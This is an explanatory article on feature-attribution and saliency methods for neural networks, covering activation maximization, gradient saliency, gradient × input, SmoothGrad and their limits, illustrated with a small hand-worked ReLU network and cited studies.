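# Feature-importance attribution in feed-forward networks: how saliency methods work and what they leave out

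## What does it mean for an input feature to matter?

A feature attribution method takes a trained neural network and a single input, and gives each input feature a score for how much it mattered to the output. An input feature is one number that goes into the network, such as the brightness of a pixel or the entry in one column of a table. For images, people usually display the scores as a second picture, called a saliency map, which is bright where the scores are high.

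People usually want feature-importance maps because they distrust accuracy figures. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out that high accuracy can come from artifacts in the data, and that in medicine or self-driving cars someone has to make sure the network relies on the correct features. How well a map can check this depends on what it means for a feature to "matter", and the word has several meanings that can give different numbers for the same network and input.

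Researchers also use "feature" to mean a learned feature, which is a pattern that a unit inside the network has come to respond to. Attribution methods score input features, not learned features.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A feed-forward network is a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output. The textbook section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the network as f(x) = fn(…f2(f1(x))). Each function is a layer, each number a layer produces is a unit, and the layers before the final one are hidden layers. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. The activation function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, the layers would reduce to a single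 weighted sum, and we could calculate each input's contribution to the output from its weight and value.

The following network has two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Its weights are hand-picked, and it will serve as the test case for each attribution method in turn:

f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 3·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Call the hidden units h1, h2 and h3, in the order in which they appear. Computing the output from the input is the forward pass. At the input (2, 1) it goes like this:

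| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Output weight | Added to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| h2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| h3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

So f(2, 1) = 4 − 3 + 0 = 1. The output has no ReLU, so it can be negative at other inputs.

A network that sorts images into classes outputs one number for each class, called a class score or logit. A final step called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. With two classes scoring 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27.

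Attribution methods mostly explain a class's score rather than its probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the function being explained as the score before softmax. A class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. If the second class's score in the example falls from 0 to −2, the first class's probability rises from 0.73 to about 0.95, although its own score has not changed. When Olah and colleagues (2017) searched for images that raise a class probability in *Feature Visualization*, they found that the easiest way was often to make the other classes unlikely. The output f of the small network stands for the score of one class.

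### The gradient and the backward pass

The gradient of a class score has one entry per input feature. Each entry is a partial derivative, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

A computer gets the gradient by working backwards from the output, and one unit is enough to show how. Let g(x) = 5·ReLU(3x − 2), at x = 1. The weighted sum is 1, the ReLU passes it, and g = 5. The backward pass starts at the output with a signal of 1 and multiplies it by the output weight, 5. At the ReLU it checks whether the unit was active on the way forward. It was, so the signal goes through unchanged, and the input weight of 3 makes it 15. That is the derivative, and a direct test agrees: moving x from 1 to 1.01 moves g from 5 to 5.15. At x = 0 the weighted sum is −2, the ReLU is shut, the signal stops there and the derivative is 0. Lecture slides from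 Stanford CS231n, a course on deep learning for computer vision, describe the ReLU as a gate that lets the gradient through where its input was positive and kills it where the input was zero or less. (At exactly zero the ReLU has a kink and no true derivative. Treating it as zero is a convention.)

When an input reaches the output through several hidden units, the backward pass adds the derivatives from all the paths. In a network with one hidden layer, it multiplies the weight from the input to each active hidden unit by the weight from that unit to the output, then sums the products. In a deeper network, it repeats this step layer by layer. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for every pixel of an image, so an attribution method can use the gradient with little computation.

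Training uses the same backward pass to compute derivatives with respect to the weights, and the training algorithm uses those derivatives to adjust the weights. Attribution keeps the weights fixed and continues the backward pass to the input.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who wants to understand a trained network might ask what a unit responds to in general, which parts of a particular input affected the output, or how the network computed that output, step by step. Two early works that people often cite together as sources of saliency methods address different questions.

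In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted to show what a unit in any layer computes. They held the weights fixed and searched for the input that makes the unit respond most strongly, a technique they named activation maximization. This shows what the unit responds to in general, rather than explaining its response to a particular image. Some of their results on handwritten digits came from networks that had not yet been trained with labels, so there was no class decision to explain.

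Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, run a given image forward through the network, pick one unit, and send a signal back to the pixels through a modified backward pass called guided backpropagation. They do this to show "the part of an image that most activates a given neuron". This mainly concerns one input and one output, but they also describe the method as a way to visualize what the higher layers have learned, and they apply it to the ten image patches that excite a unit most, which helps show what the unit responds to in general. They argue that a reasonable reconstruction has to start from a real image, because the higher layers respond to so many variants of a thing that no single image excites a unit most. They build on the "deconvolutional network" of Zeiler and Fergus, an earlier way of projecting a unit's activity back onto the image,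 and do not cite the 2009 report.

The terminology has added to the confusion. Olah and colleagues noted in 2017 that the literature had used many names for attribution, including "feature visualization", which is now the usual name for the search that Erhan and colleagues introduced.

To learn about a particular photograph of a car, one has to ask which of its features make it representative of a car. Searching for the input that a network scores as most car-like answers a more general question. Montavon and colleagues consider adding a penalty to this search for straying from the photograph. As the penalty grows, the search returns inputs closer and closer to the photograph, and eventually the photograph itself, from which we learn nothing new.

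A pair of scores for x1 and x2 doesn't show which intermediate quantities the network computed or how it combined them. For the small network at (2, 1), a full account of those steps is that h1 took the sum of the inputs less 1 and contributed twice that, h2 took x1 minus x2 and subtracted three times that, and h3 output 0 because x2 was not larger than x1. Montavon and colleagues use "understanding" to mean a functional understanding of the network's behaviour and set aside a "mechanistic or algorithmic" one. Sarpong and Commey likewise place mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, outside their survey. Olah and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, note that feature visualization can show what a network detects without showing how it combines those detections into a decision. They hoped that attribution could show this if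 applied between hidden layers as well as from output to input.

### Small changes, removal and shares

Even within the question about this input and this output, "mattered" can mean at least three things.

An input feature can matter in the sense that a small change to it affects the output, which is what the gradient measures. As Montavon and colleagues explain, the gradient of a network that detects cars shows what would make an image more or less a car, whereas a person looking at a saliency map probably wanted to know what makes it a car. The difference appears even in the simplest models, because the derivative of a linear term is its coefficient, however large or small the input is. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports that in a regression model, the gradient consistently gave the inputs with linear effects a relevance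 close to one. The paper therefore classes plain gradients as measures of sensitivity, unsuited to measuring a feature's effect on an individual prediction. It puts guided backpropagation in the same group, though without testing it.

A feature can have a zero gradient and still be the whole reason for the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the derivative is 0, even though the output of 1 is due entirely to x.

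Perhaps a feature matters to the extent that removing it lowers the output. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar et al., 2021) bases importance on this drop, which it calls the feature's marginal contribution. But a network needs a value for every input, so the removed value has to be replaced with another, called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices, which include zero, the average over the data, a random training example and, for images, a blurred copy. Each represents absence differently and can give the feature a different score.

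Even with a settled baseline, removal has a second difficulty. The effects of removing inputs one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them all. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 at (1, 1), and setting either input to a baseline of zero reduces the output to 0. Each input has a removal effect of 1, so the effects add up to 2, although setting both to zero changes the output by only 1. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) also outputs 1 at (1, 1), but here either input is enough by itself to produce that output. Setting just one to zero changes nothing, so each has a removal effect of 0, even though setting both to zero reduces the output to 0.

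Cases like these lead people to use the third meaning, a share of the score. The shares have to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. One way to calculate them is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages a feature's marginal contribution over all the combinations of other features that might be present. In both of the two-input examples, it gives each input one half. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that one function needs both inputs and the other needs only one.

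The terms "local" and "global" are of little help in keeping these meanings apart, because researchers define them differently. Ancona and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call an attribution local if it describes the effect of infinitesimal changes and global if it describes a feature's marginal effect relative to a baseline. Sarpong and Commey call any attribution for a single prediction local, whether or not it uses a baseline.

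*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three conditions under which a feature might be said not to matter to a prediction function: the function does not depend on the feature anywhere, it does not depend on the feature in some neighbourhood of the input, or its derivative with respect to the feature is zero at the input. For smooth functions, each condition implies the next, but the converses do not hold. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 meets the second and third conditions but not the first, and x² at x = 0 meets only the third.

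Raskutti and colleagues also define irrelevance in ways that concern the world and the data more than any one network. A feature may be irrelevant because it is statistically independent of the outcome, adds no information once the other features are known, is unnecessary for accurate prediction, or has no causal effect. A network can ignore a column of a table that is strongly associated with the disease it predicts, or depend heavily on one that has no causal effect. They treat these as different scientific questions, so two methods that disagree about a feature may not be estimating the same quantity. That seems right, and it means that a score is hard to interpret without knowing which question the method addresses.

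The small network produced a score of 1 at (2, 1), and it isn't obvious which input mattered more. Both inputs feed all three hidden units with weights of 1 or −1, so the size of the weights doesn't distinguish the inputs. The value of x1 is twice that of x2, but x1 also increases h2, the only hidden unit that lowers the score.

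## How does activation maximization show what a unit responds to?

Activation maximization searches for the input that would make a unit respond most strongly. It doesn't analyze a given input, so it can't show which feature mattered more at (2, 1). The search uses the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the input, and several methods that do score a given input's features start from the same gradient.

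The obvious way to find out what excites a unit is to look through the training images for the ones that excite it most. Erhan and colleagues saw problems with this. Someone has to decide how many images to keep and then work out what they have in common, and perhaps only part of each image produced the response. They also saw no need to restrict the search to the dataset. If h(x) is the unit's activation at input x and the weights stay fixed, one can look for

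x* = arg max h(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Activation maximization searches for the input of length ρ at which the unit's activation h is largest. The length (or norm) is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the length weren't fixed, the search could often raise the activation without limit by scaling up the input.

Erhan and colleagues defined h as the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, before the activation function. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the best input of a given length can be found without a search because it is proportional to the unit's weights, called its filter. In the small network, h1 has the filter (1, 1). The input (2, 1) has length √5, about 2.24, and among all inputs of that length h1 responds most to (1.58, 1.58). Units in higher layers have no such formula, so finding their best inputs requires a search.

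### The search, step by step

Erhan and colleagues started from an image of random pixels between 0 and 1 and moved it a small step in the direction of the gradient of h. The step changes the image's length, so they rescaled the image to the average length in the dataset before repeating the cycle. They describe the stopping rule both as a maximum number of steps and as the point where the activation hardly rises any more. They let pixel values go outside the range of real images because forcing the digit patterns to stay between 0 and 1 gave worse results.

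The same loop works on the output f of the small network. Starting from (2, 1), where the gradient is (−1, 5), a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.9, 1.5). That input has length 2.42, and shrinking it back to the starting length of 2.24 gives (1.76, 1.39).

| Step | Input | f | Gradient at that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1 | (−1, 5) |
| 1 | (1.76, 1.39) | 3.17 | (−1, 5) |
| 2 | (1.48, 1.68) | 4.52 | (1, 3) |
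| End | (0.71, 2.12) | 5.07 | (1, 3) |

The gradient changes at step 2 because x2 is now larger than x1, which turns off h2 and turns on h3. The search ends when the input points in the same direction as the gradient, because another step would change only the input's length, and the rescaling would undo that change.

From (−2, 1), where only h3 is active and the gradient is (−1, 1), the search raises the score from 3 to 3.16 and stops at (−1.58, 1.58). This point is a local maximum. It is lower than the other peak, but no direction from it leads uphill. Erhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested averaging the resulting patterns, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all.

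### What the 2009 experiments found

"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" tested activation maximization on two kinds of network. One was a deep belief net, which learns to model its data one layer at a time, without labels, and can generate new samples. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, in which each layer learns to rebuild its input from a corrupted copy. The data were 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels, made by applying random elastic deformations to MNIST digits, and 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12×12 pixels.

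"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" (Erhan et al., 2009) ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the pattern with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum activations. This was surprising because a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the input and could have many separate peaks. The paper suggests that either the starts were consistently lucky or units in these networks tend to have a single main peak.

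A pattern that excites one unit might excite all the others too, and so reveal little about that unit. To check, the researchers fed each unit's pattern to the network and recorded how every unit responded, correcting for units that respond to very many patterns. Each pattern mostly excited its own unit. On digit images, some third-layer patterns looked roughly like digits. On natural images, the researchers found gratings in the second layer of the belief net and corner detectors in the higher layers of the autoencoder.

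The search also changed their opinion of the belief net trained on natural images. They might have dismissed it as a bad model because its first-layer filters lacked the clean, edge-like look that people expect, but the patterns the search found for its second layer included edge detectors.

Searches from different starting points no longer converged to a single pattern on patches of 20×20 pixels. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked on the digits and the smaller patches because those data are relatively simple.

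### Two rival techniques, and the gradient of a two-layer unit

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximization with two other ways of picturing a unit. The first works only for networks that can generate data, such as the belief net. It holds the unit at 1, lets the network generate many images, and displays the images or their average. The two methods should agree if the images cluster tightly enough around one pattern, but the samples looked like whole digits and the maximized patterns looked more like parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might represent the unit more accurately, because a sample also reflects all the other units that helped generate it.

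Lee and colleagues published the second alternative in 2008. It represents a second-layer unit as a sum of the first-layer filters most strongly connected to it, weighted by the strength of those connections. Erhan and colleagues kept 100 filters, a number they chose by eye, and found that this method tended to recover only parts of the patterns that activation maximization found. They had no objective measure for any of these comparisons and judged them by eye.

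A short derivation shows how the weighted sum relates to the search. Take a second-layer unit

h(x) = Σₖ vₖ·s(wₖ·x)

where wₖ is the filter of the k-th first-layer unit, vₖ is the weight from that unit to h, and s is the sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped activation function that these networks used instead of the ReLU. The derivative of s is s(1 − s), so by the chain rule

∂h/∂x = Σₖ vₖ·sₖ(1 − sₖ)·wₖ

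where sₖ is the k-th unit's output. Lee's picture is Σₖ vₖwₖ, which is the same sum without the factor sₖ(1 − sₖ). If every first-layer unit is near the middle of its range, the factors are all close to 1/4, and the gradient points in roughly the direction of Lee's picture. But a first-layer unit can saturate, meaning that its output is so close to 0 or 1 that changes in the input barely affect it. A unit with a weighted sum of 0 has a factor of 0.25, and one with a weighted sum of 4 has a factor of about 0.018, so its filter counts for about 14 times less. Which units saturate depends on x, so the gradient changes as the search moves and Lee's picture stays fixed.

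For a ReLU, the factor is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. The weighted sum of all three filters in the small network is 2·(1, 1) − 3·(1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (−2, 6). Scaled to length 2.24, the sum becomes (−0.71, 2.12), where f is 3.66, compared with 5.07 at the true peak. The sum has the wrong sign for x1 because it includes the filter of h2, which is inactive at the peak.

The gradient in this derivation can also be computed just once, at a real image, without a search. Its absolute values then form a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced these maps for image classifiers.

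### From digits to photographs

In the same paper, Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximization to a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Labels make it easy to choose a target, because each output unit stands for a known class. They subtracted a penalty, λ‖x‖², from the class score instead of fixing the image's length. The resulting images were somewhat recognizable, and each mixed several aspects of its class's appearance.

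On large networks, the plain search mostly produces noise. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, list the typical faults as extreme pixel values, high-frequency patterns and repeated motifs with no overall structure. They suggest that the high frequencies may come from differences in how strongly filters activate. Filters for coarse edges had an average activation of 90, and filters for fine edges only 5.4. To use both, the next layer may need larger weights on the fine-edge filters, and the backward pass then multiplies the signal by those larger weights. *Feature Visualization* instead points to pooling and strided convolutions, which shrink the image between layers and leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

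Researchers dealt with the noise by adding regularizers, which are penalties or operations that push the search towards images people can read. Yosinski and colleagues alternated each gradient step with a clean-up step and tried four kinds:

- shrinking all pixel values slightly, so that a few extreme ones can't dominate
- blurring the image
- setting pixels with small values to zero
- setting pixels that contribute little to the activation to zero

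Yosinski and colleagues tested 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that produced different styles of recognizable image. Olah and colleagues randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly before each optimization step, to favor patterns that excite the unit despite these changes. They also optimized the image's spatial frequencies rather than its pixels.

A stronger approach is to search only among images that a second network can generate. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a generator network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and the search adjusts the code. The images look much better, but Olah and colleagues warned that with all such learned priors, it can be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the prior. That seems to me a serious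 drawback if the purpose is to find out what the network has learned, because the generator would supply a whole animal even if the classifier relied on a patch of its fur.

### Units with more than one preferred pattern

A single maximized image can hide much of what a unit does. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel (a set of units that apply the same filter across the image) that responds most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers on a blanket. The flowers partly appeared in the synthetic images but not in the nine training images that excited the channel most. Olah and colleagues added a term to the search that rewards differences among a set of images. The plain search had suggested that one unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads, but the varied set suggested that it responds to fur texture. Dataset images broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour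 and texture. Olah and colleagues also found a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars, which led them to doubt that single units are the right things to study.

These cases weaken the 2009 finding that most starting points lead to the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random images often converge to similar results even for units that respond to several things, so agreement between searches doesn't show that a unit responds to only one pattern. They also note that a pattern may not be specific to its unit. An image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit too, because the two antelopes look alike.

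The search can also maximize other quantities, as long as they have a gradient. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity using features, only a few of which are active at once. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) first identifies the units that contributed to a particular prediction, then searches for an image that maximizes the sum of their activations. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses networks that predict brain-scan responses, and produces images that maximize the predicted response of single points or whole regions in the human visual system.

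### Do the images help people predict a unit's behaviour?

For a decade researchers judged these images mainly by eye. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the images help people predict what excites a channel. Participants saw reference images for a channel in Inception V1, an image classifier, then chose which of two new photographs excited that channel strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references from Olah's method and 92% of the time with natural photographs that strongly excite the channel, which the experimenters had included as a simple baseline. Guessing would give 50%. Participants also answered faster and with more confidence when they used the natural photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that the experimenters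 had picked for their readable images gave much the same result as random ones. The samples were small, with 10 participants in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

Olah and colleagues had argued that synthetic images have another advantage: they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Photographs of dogs' eyes, for example, usually include the rest of the face, so it is hard to tell from them which of the two a unit needs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different patch, and asked crowd workers which version excited the unit more. The workers were right 67% of the time with synthetic reference images and 60% of the time with no references. Natural photographs, blurred photographs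 and a mixture of natural and synthetic images all helped about as much as the synthetic ones, so the experiment did not show the special advantage that Olah and colleagues had proposed.

Both experiments used one network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Natural images were more helpful than synthetic ones for every network, and larger networks or larger training sets didn't make units easier to predict. Synthetic images worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool a classifier) than for its ordinary version, which fits the idea that noise-like patterns are part of the problem. The scores of about 80% for natural images came from an easy version of the task, which used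 photographs that drew very high or very low responses from a unit. Performance fell sharply when the responses were less extreme.

Newer methods may have narrowed the gap. *VITAL* (2025) matches the statistics of the synthetic image to those of real ones, and in a study with 58 participants its images were easier to understand than those of earlier synthesis methods, though natural photographs are a harder standard to beat. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tests understanding by asking people to describe a feature in their own words and using the CLIP model to measure how well the description fits the images that activate the feature most strongly.

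### Networks that produce misleading images

Activation maximization can produce a clear image that misrepresents what a unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the search returned images of their choosing while the networks classified photographs almost as before. One alteration adds a small detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during a search. For photographs, the detector blocks the signal from a donut unit, so the altered unit responds to feathers. During a search, it blocks the signal from the feather unit instead, so the search produces a donut. When they altered the whole last layer of Inception V1 this way, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

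Their other alteration needs no detector, because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. They added units with biases so negative that these units stay at zero for photographs and become active only beyond that range, where they control the search. Activation maximization then produced nearly identical images for all 512 units in one layer of a different network, and that network's accuracy did not change.

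Making these changes requires access to the network, so they matter most for audits, where a company might want to hide something from a regulator. For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether a synthetic image of a class excites the same units as photographs of that class. They found that in the unaltered Inception V1, through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic image's activations resembled those of the class's photographs about as little as the activations of photographs from unrelated classes did. The similarity rose in the last third. They concluded that feature visualization doesn't explain how the network processes natural images. The check covered only output units in one network with one method. A synthetic image could reasonably differ from photographs in the earliest layers, but the mismatch continued into layers that supposedly detect parts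 of objects.

They also proved a limit on how well the results of such a search can predict a unit's other responses. Take any rule that makes these predictions from the inputs that maximize and minimize the unit's response, and the responses at those two inputs. Some network matches this information but makes the rule wrong, at some input, by at least half the unit's range. Always guessing the midpoint of the range is never off by more than that. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often errors this large occur in trained networks.

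A maximum can reveal little about how a network scores other inputs. In the small network, changing the output weight of h2 from −3 to −30 doesn't move either of the peaks that the searches found or change their scores, because h2 outputs zero at both. The same change lowers the score at (2, 1) from 1 to −26.

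## What does the gradient of a class score say about the input?

Gradient saliency uses each entry of the gradient at a given input as the score for the corresponding input feature. It is the simplest attribution method, and many others modify it.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient to explain individual predictions from any kind of classifier. Existing methods ranked features over a whole dataset, but a feature can matter for some examples and not for others. For a two-class classifier, Baehrens et al. defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of p(x), the probability of the positive class, at that input. A positive entry means that a small increase in the corresponding feature raises this probability.

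They tested this on a problem where chemists already knew much of the answer. Their classifier, a Gaussian process, predicted whether a compound causes mutations in DNA from counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained it on 2,000 compounds, computed gradients for another 4,512, and ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth ranked 81st, and very few compounds contained it. The five substructures known to counteract mutagenic ones had a mean rank of 138. Epoxides usually make compounds mutagenic, but not steroids, and the gradients reflected this known exception. Almost all the steroids with epoxides had epoxide gradients just below zero.

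### Saliency maps for photographs

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers, using the class score instead of the probability. They started with a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image written as a list of pixel values. In such a model, they argued, the size of each weight shows the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image I₀:

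S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. The vector w is the gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute, and b is the constant that makes the two sides equal at I₀. To turn w into a map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry, so the map is bright wherever a small change would strongly raise or lower the score. For colour images, which have three values per pixel, they kept the largest of the three absolute derivatives. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 for red, green and blue gets a saliency of 0.7.

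It is sometimes useful to discard the gradient's sign by taking absolute values. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that this gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the sign in these photographs depends on context, since making a ball brighter raises its class score if the background is dark and lowers it if the background is light. But on MNIST, where the digits are always white, a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class.

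Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and used saliency maps to enter the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, in which a program has to draw a box around the object. A saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used the map to start a colour-segmentation algorithm. The algorithm took the object's colours from the most salient 5% of pixels and the background's colours from the least salient 30%, then used them to divide the image into object and background. They drew a box around the largest connected region of object pixels, and did this for each of the network's top five classes.

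The localization error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for the same team's entry the year before, which was trained on images with bounding boxes. That is a good result for a network trained only on image labels, though the segmentation step contributed to it. The test also measures how well the method locates the object, which may differ from what the network relied on. If a network recognized boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and do badly in this test.

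### The gradient of the small network

At (2, 1), h1 and h2 are active and h3 is not. The backward pass gives 2·(1, 1) through h1 and −3·(1, −1) through h2, which add up to a gradient of (−1, 5). Small changes to the inputs confirm this. Raising x1 to 2.1 makes h1 = 2.1 and h2 = 1.1, so f falls from 1 to 4.2 − 3.3 = 0.9. Raising x2 to 1.1 instead increases f to 1.5. By this measure, x2 matters five times as much as x1. A saliency map with absolute values would be (1, 5), which hides that raising x1 lowers the class score.

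For a ReLU network, the linear approximation is exact until some hidden unit switches on or off. In this example, with x1 fixed at 2, the approximation stays exact until x2 reaches 2. At (2, 3) it gives a score of 11, but f is 9, because h2 has switched off and h3 has switched on.

A gradient doesn't take account of how large the input is. A common modification, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

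score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, this is exactly what the feature adds to the output. In the small network it gives (−2, 5), which sums to 3, although f is 1. Writing out the active part of the network shows where the other −2 went:

f(x1, x2) = 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − 3(x1 − x2) = −x1 + 5·x2 − 2

The −2 is h1's bias multiplied by its output weight. It is the b in Simonyan's approximation, and gradient × input doesn't assign it to any feature. In a ReLU network without biases, the scores would add up exactly to the output.

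The product of an input and its gradient can differ from the effect of setting that input to zero. For x2, the two match, because the product is 5 and f falls by 5, from 1 at (2, 1) to −4 at (2, 0). For x1, the product is −2, so f would rise to 3 if the two matched again, but f(0, 1) is still 1. Hidden units switch on and off as x1 goes from 2 to 0, and the gradient at (2, 1) doesn't account for those changes.

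The multiplication creates two further problems. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0, so if black is 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. They also warn that these maps may look sharper because of edges in the image, which can appear in the map even where the gradient has none.

The scores also depend on how the input is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that computed the same outputs for the same MNIST digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The gradients were identical, but gradient × input gave different maps. The same thing happens in the small network if we subtract 1 from both inputs and change the bias of h1 from −1 to 1 to compensate. The input (2, 1) becomes (1, 0), f is still 1 and the gradient is still (−1, 5), but gradient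 × input changes from (−2, 5) to (−1, 0).

### When the gradient is close to zero

Baehrens and colleagues described saturation in their 2009 paper, using three clusters of points in a row. The middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. Horizontal position determines the class, but the class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so its gradient there is zero and the method gives no explanation for the most typical member of the class.

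This problem is worse for class probabilities, whose gradients shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two scores. This factor is about 0.2 when p is 0.73 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Using the score removes the factor, but a score can also be flat if the hidden units have saturated or switched off. Raskutti and colleagues report that the saliency maps of correctly predicted examples were close to zero in their experiments.

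Baehrens and colleagues suggested using second derivatives where the first are zero. In the three-cluster example, these derivatives show that horizontal position matters but don't single out a direction, since moving either way lowers the probability. This method fails wherever the function is completely flat, and it doesn't help with the score of a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear and so has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere. They also suggested differentiating a smoother approximation of the classifier. The approximation has a usable gradient further from the class boundary, but that gradient explains the approximation rather than the original classifier.

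Integrated gradients, a later method, averages the gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Raskutti and colleagues found that this avoided the near-zero maps, because gradients partway along the path were large even for correctly classified examples. The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline.

### Noise, and averaging it away

Gradient maps of photographs usually have bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might be important to the network's classification, or the gradient might fluctuate so quickly that its value at one exact image means little. To test the second explanation, they added a tiny amount of random noise to a photograph in small steps. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives for a single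 pixel changed greatly.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n noisy copies of the image and averages the gradient maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

M(x) is the gradient at x, and each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that the best maps came from setting σ between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values, and that increasing the number of copies beyond 50 made little visible difference. Adding noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with the averaging worked best.

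In the small network, if σ is 0.1, practically every noisy copy of (2, 1) has the same active units, and the average gradient is still (−1, 5). If σ is 1, about 24% of the copies have x2 larger than x1, which switches h2 off and h3 on, and about 8% switch h1 off. The average gradient becomes (−0.68, 4.36), which is not the gradient in any region of the network. It describes a neighbourhood of (2, 1) whose size depends on σ.

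SmoothGrad requires choosing σ and running about 50 backward passes instead of one. Some of the noisy copies also contain pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these copies add noise to the map, and puts their proportion as high as 12.6%.

A more serious concern is that Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, because they had no correct map to compare them with. If the network does use scattered pixels, averaging removes true information and makes the map look more believable. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad with similar settings, still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects learned features or limitations of the attribution method.

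### Grad-CAM trades detail for location

Pixel-level maps are also poor at separating two classes in one image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for the two classes, and it makes the same criticism of plain gradient maps.

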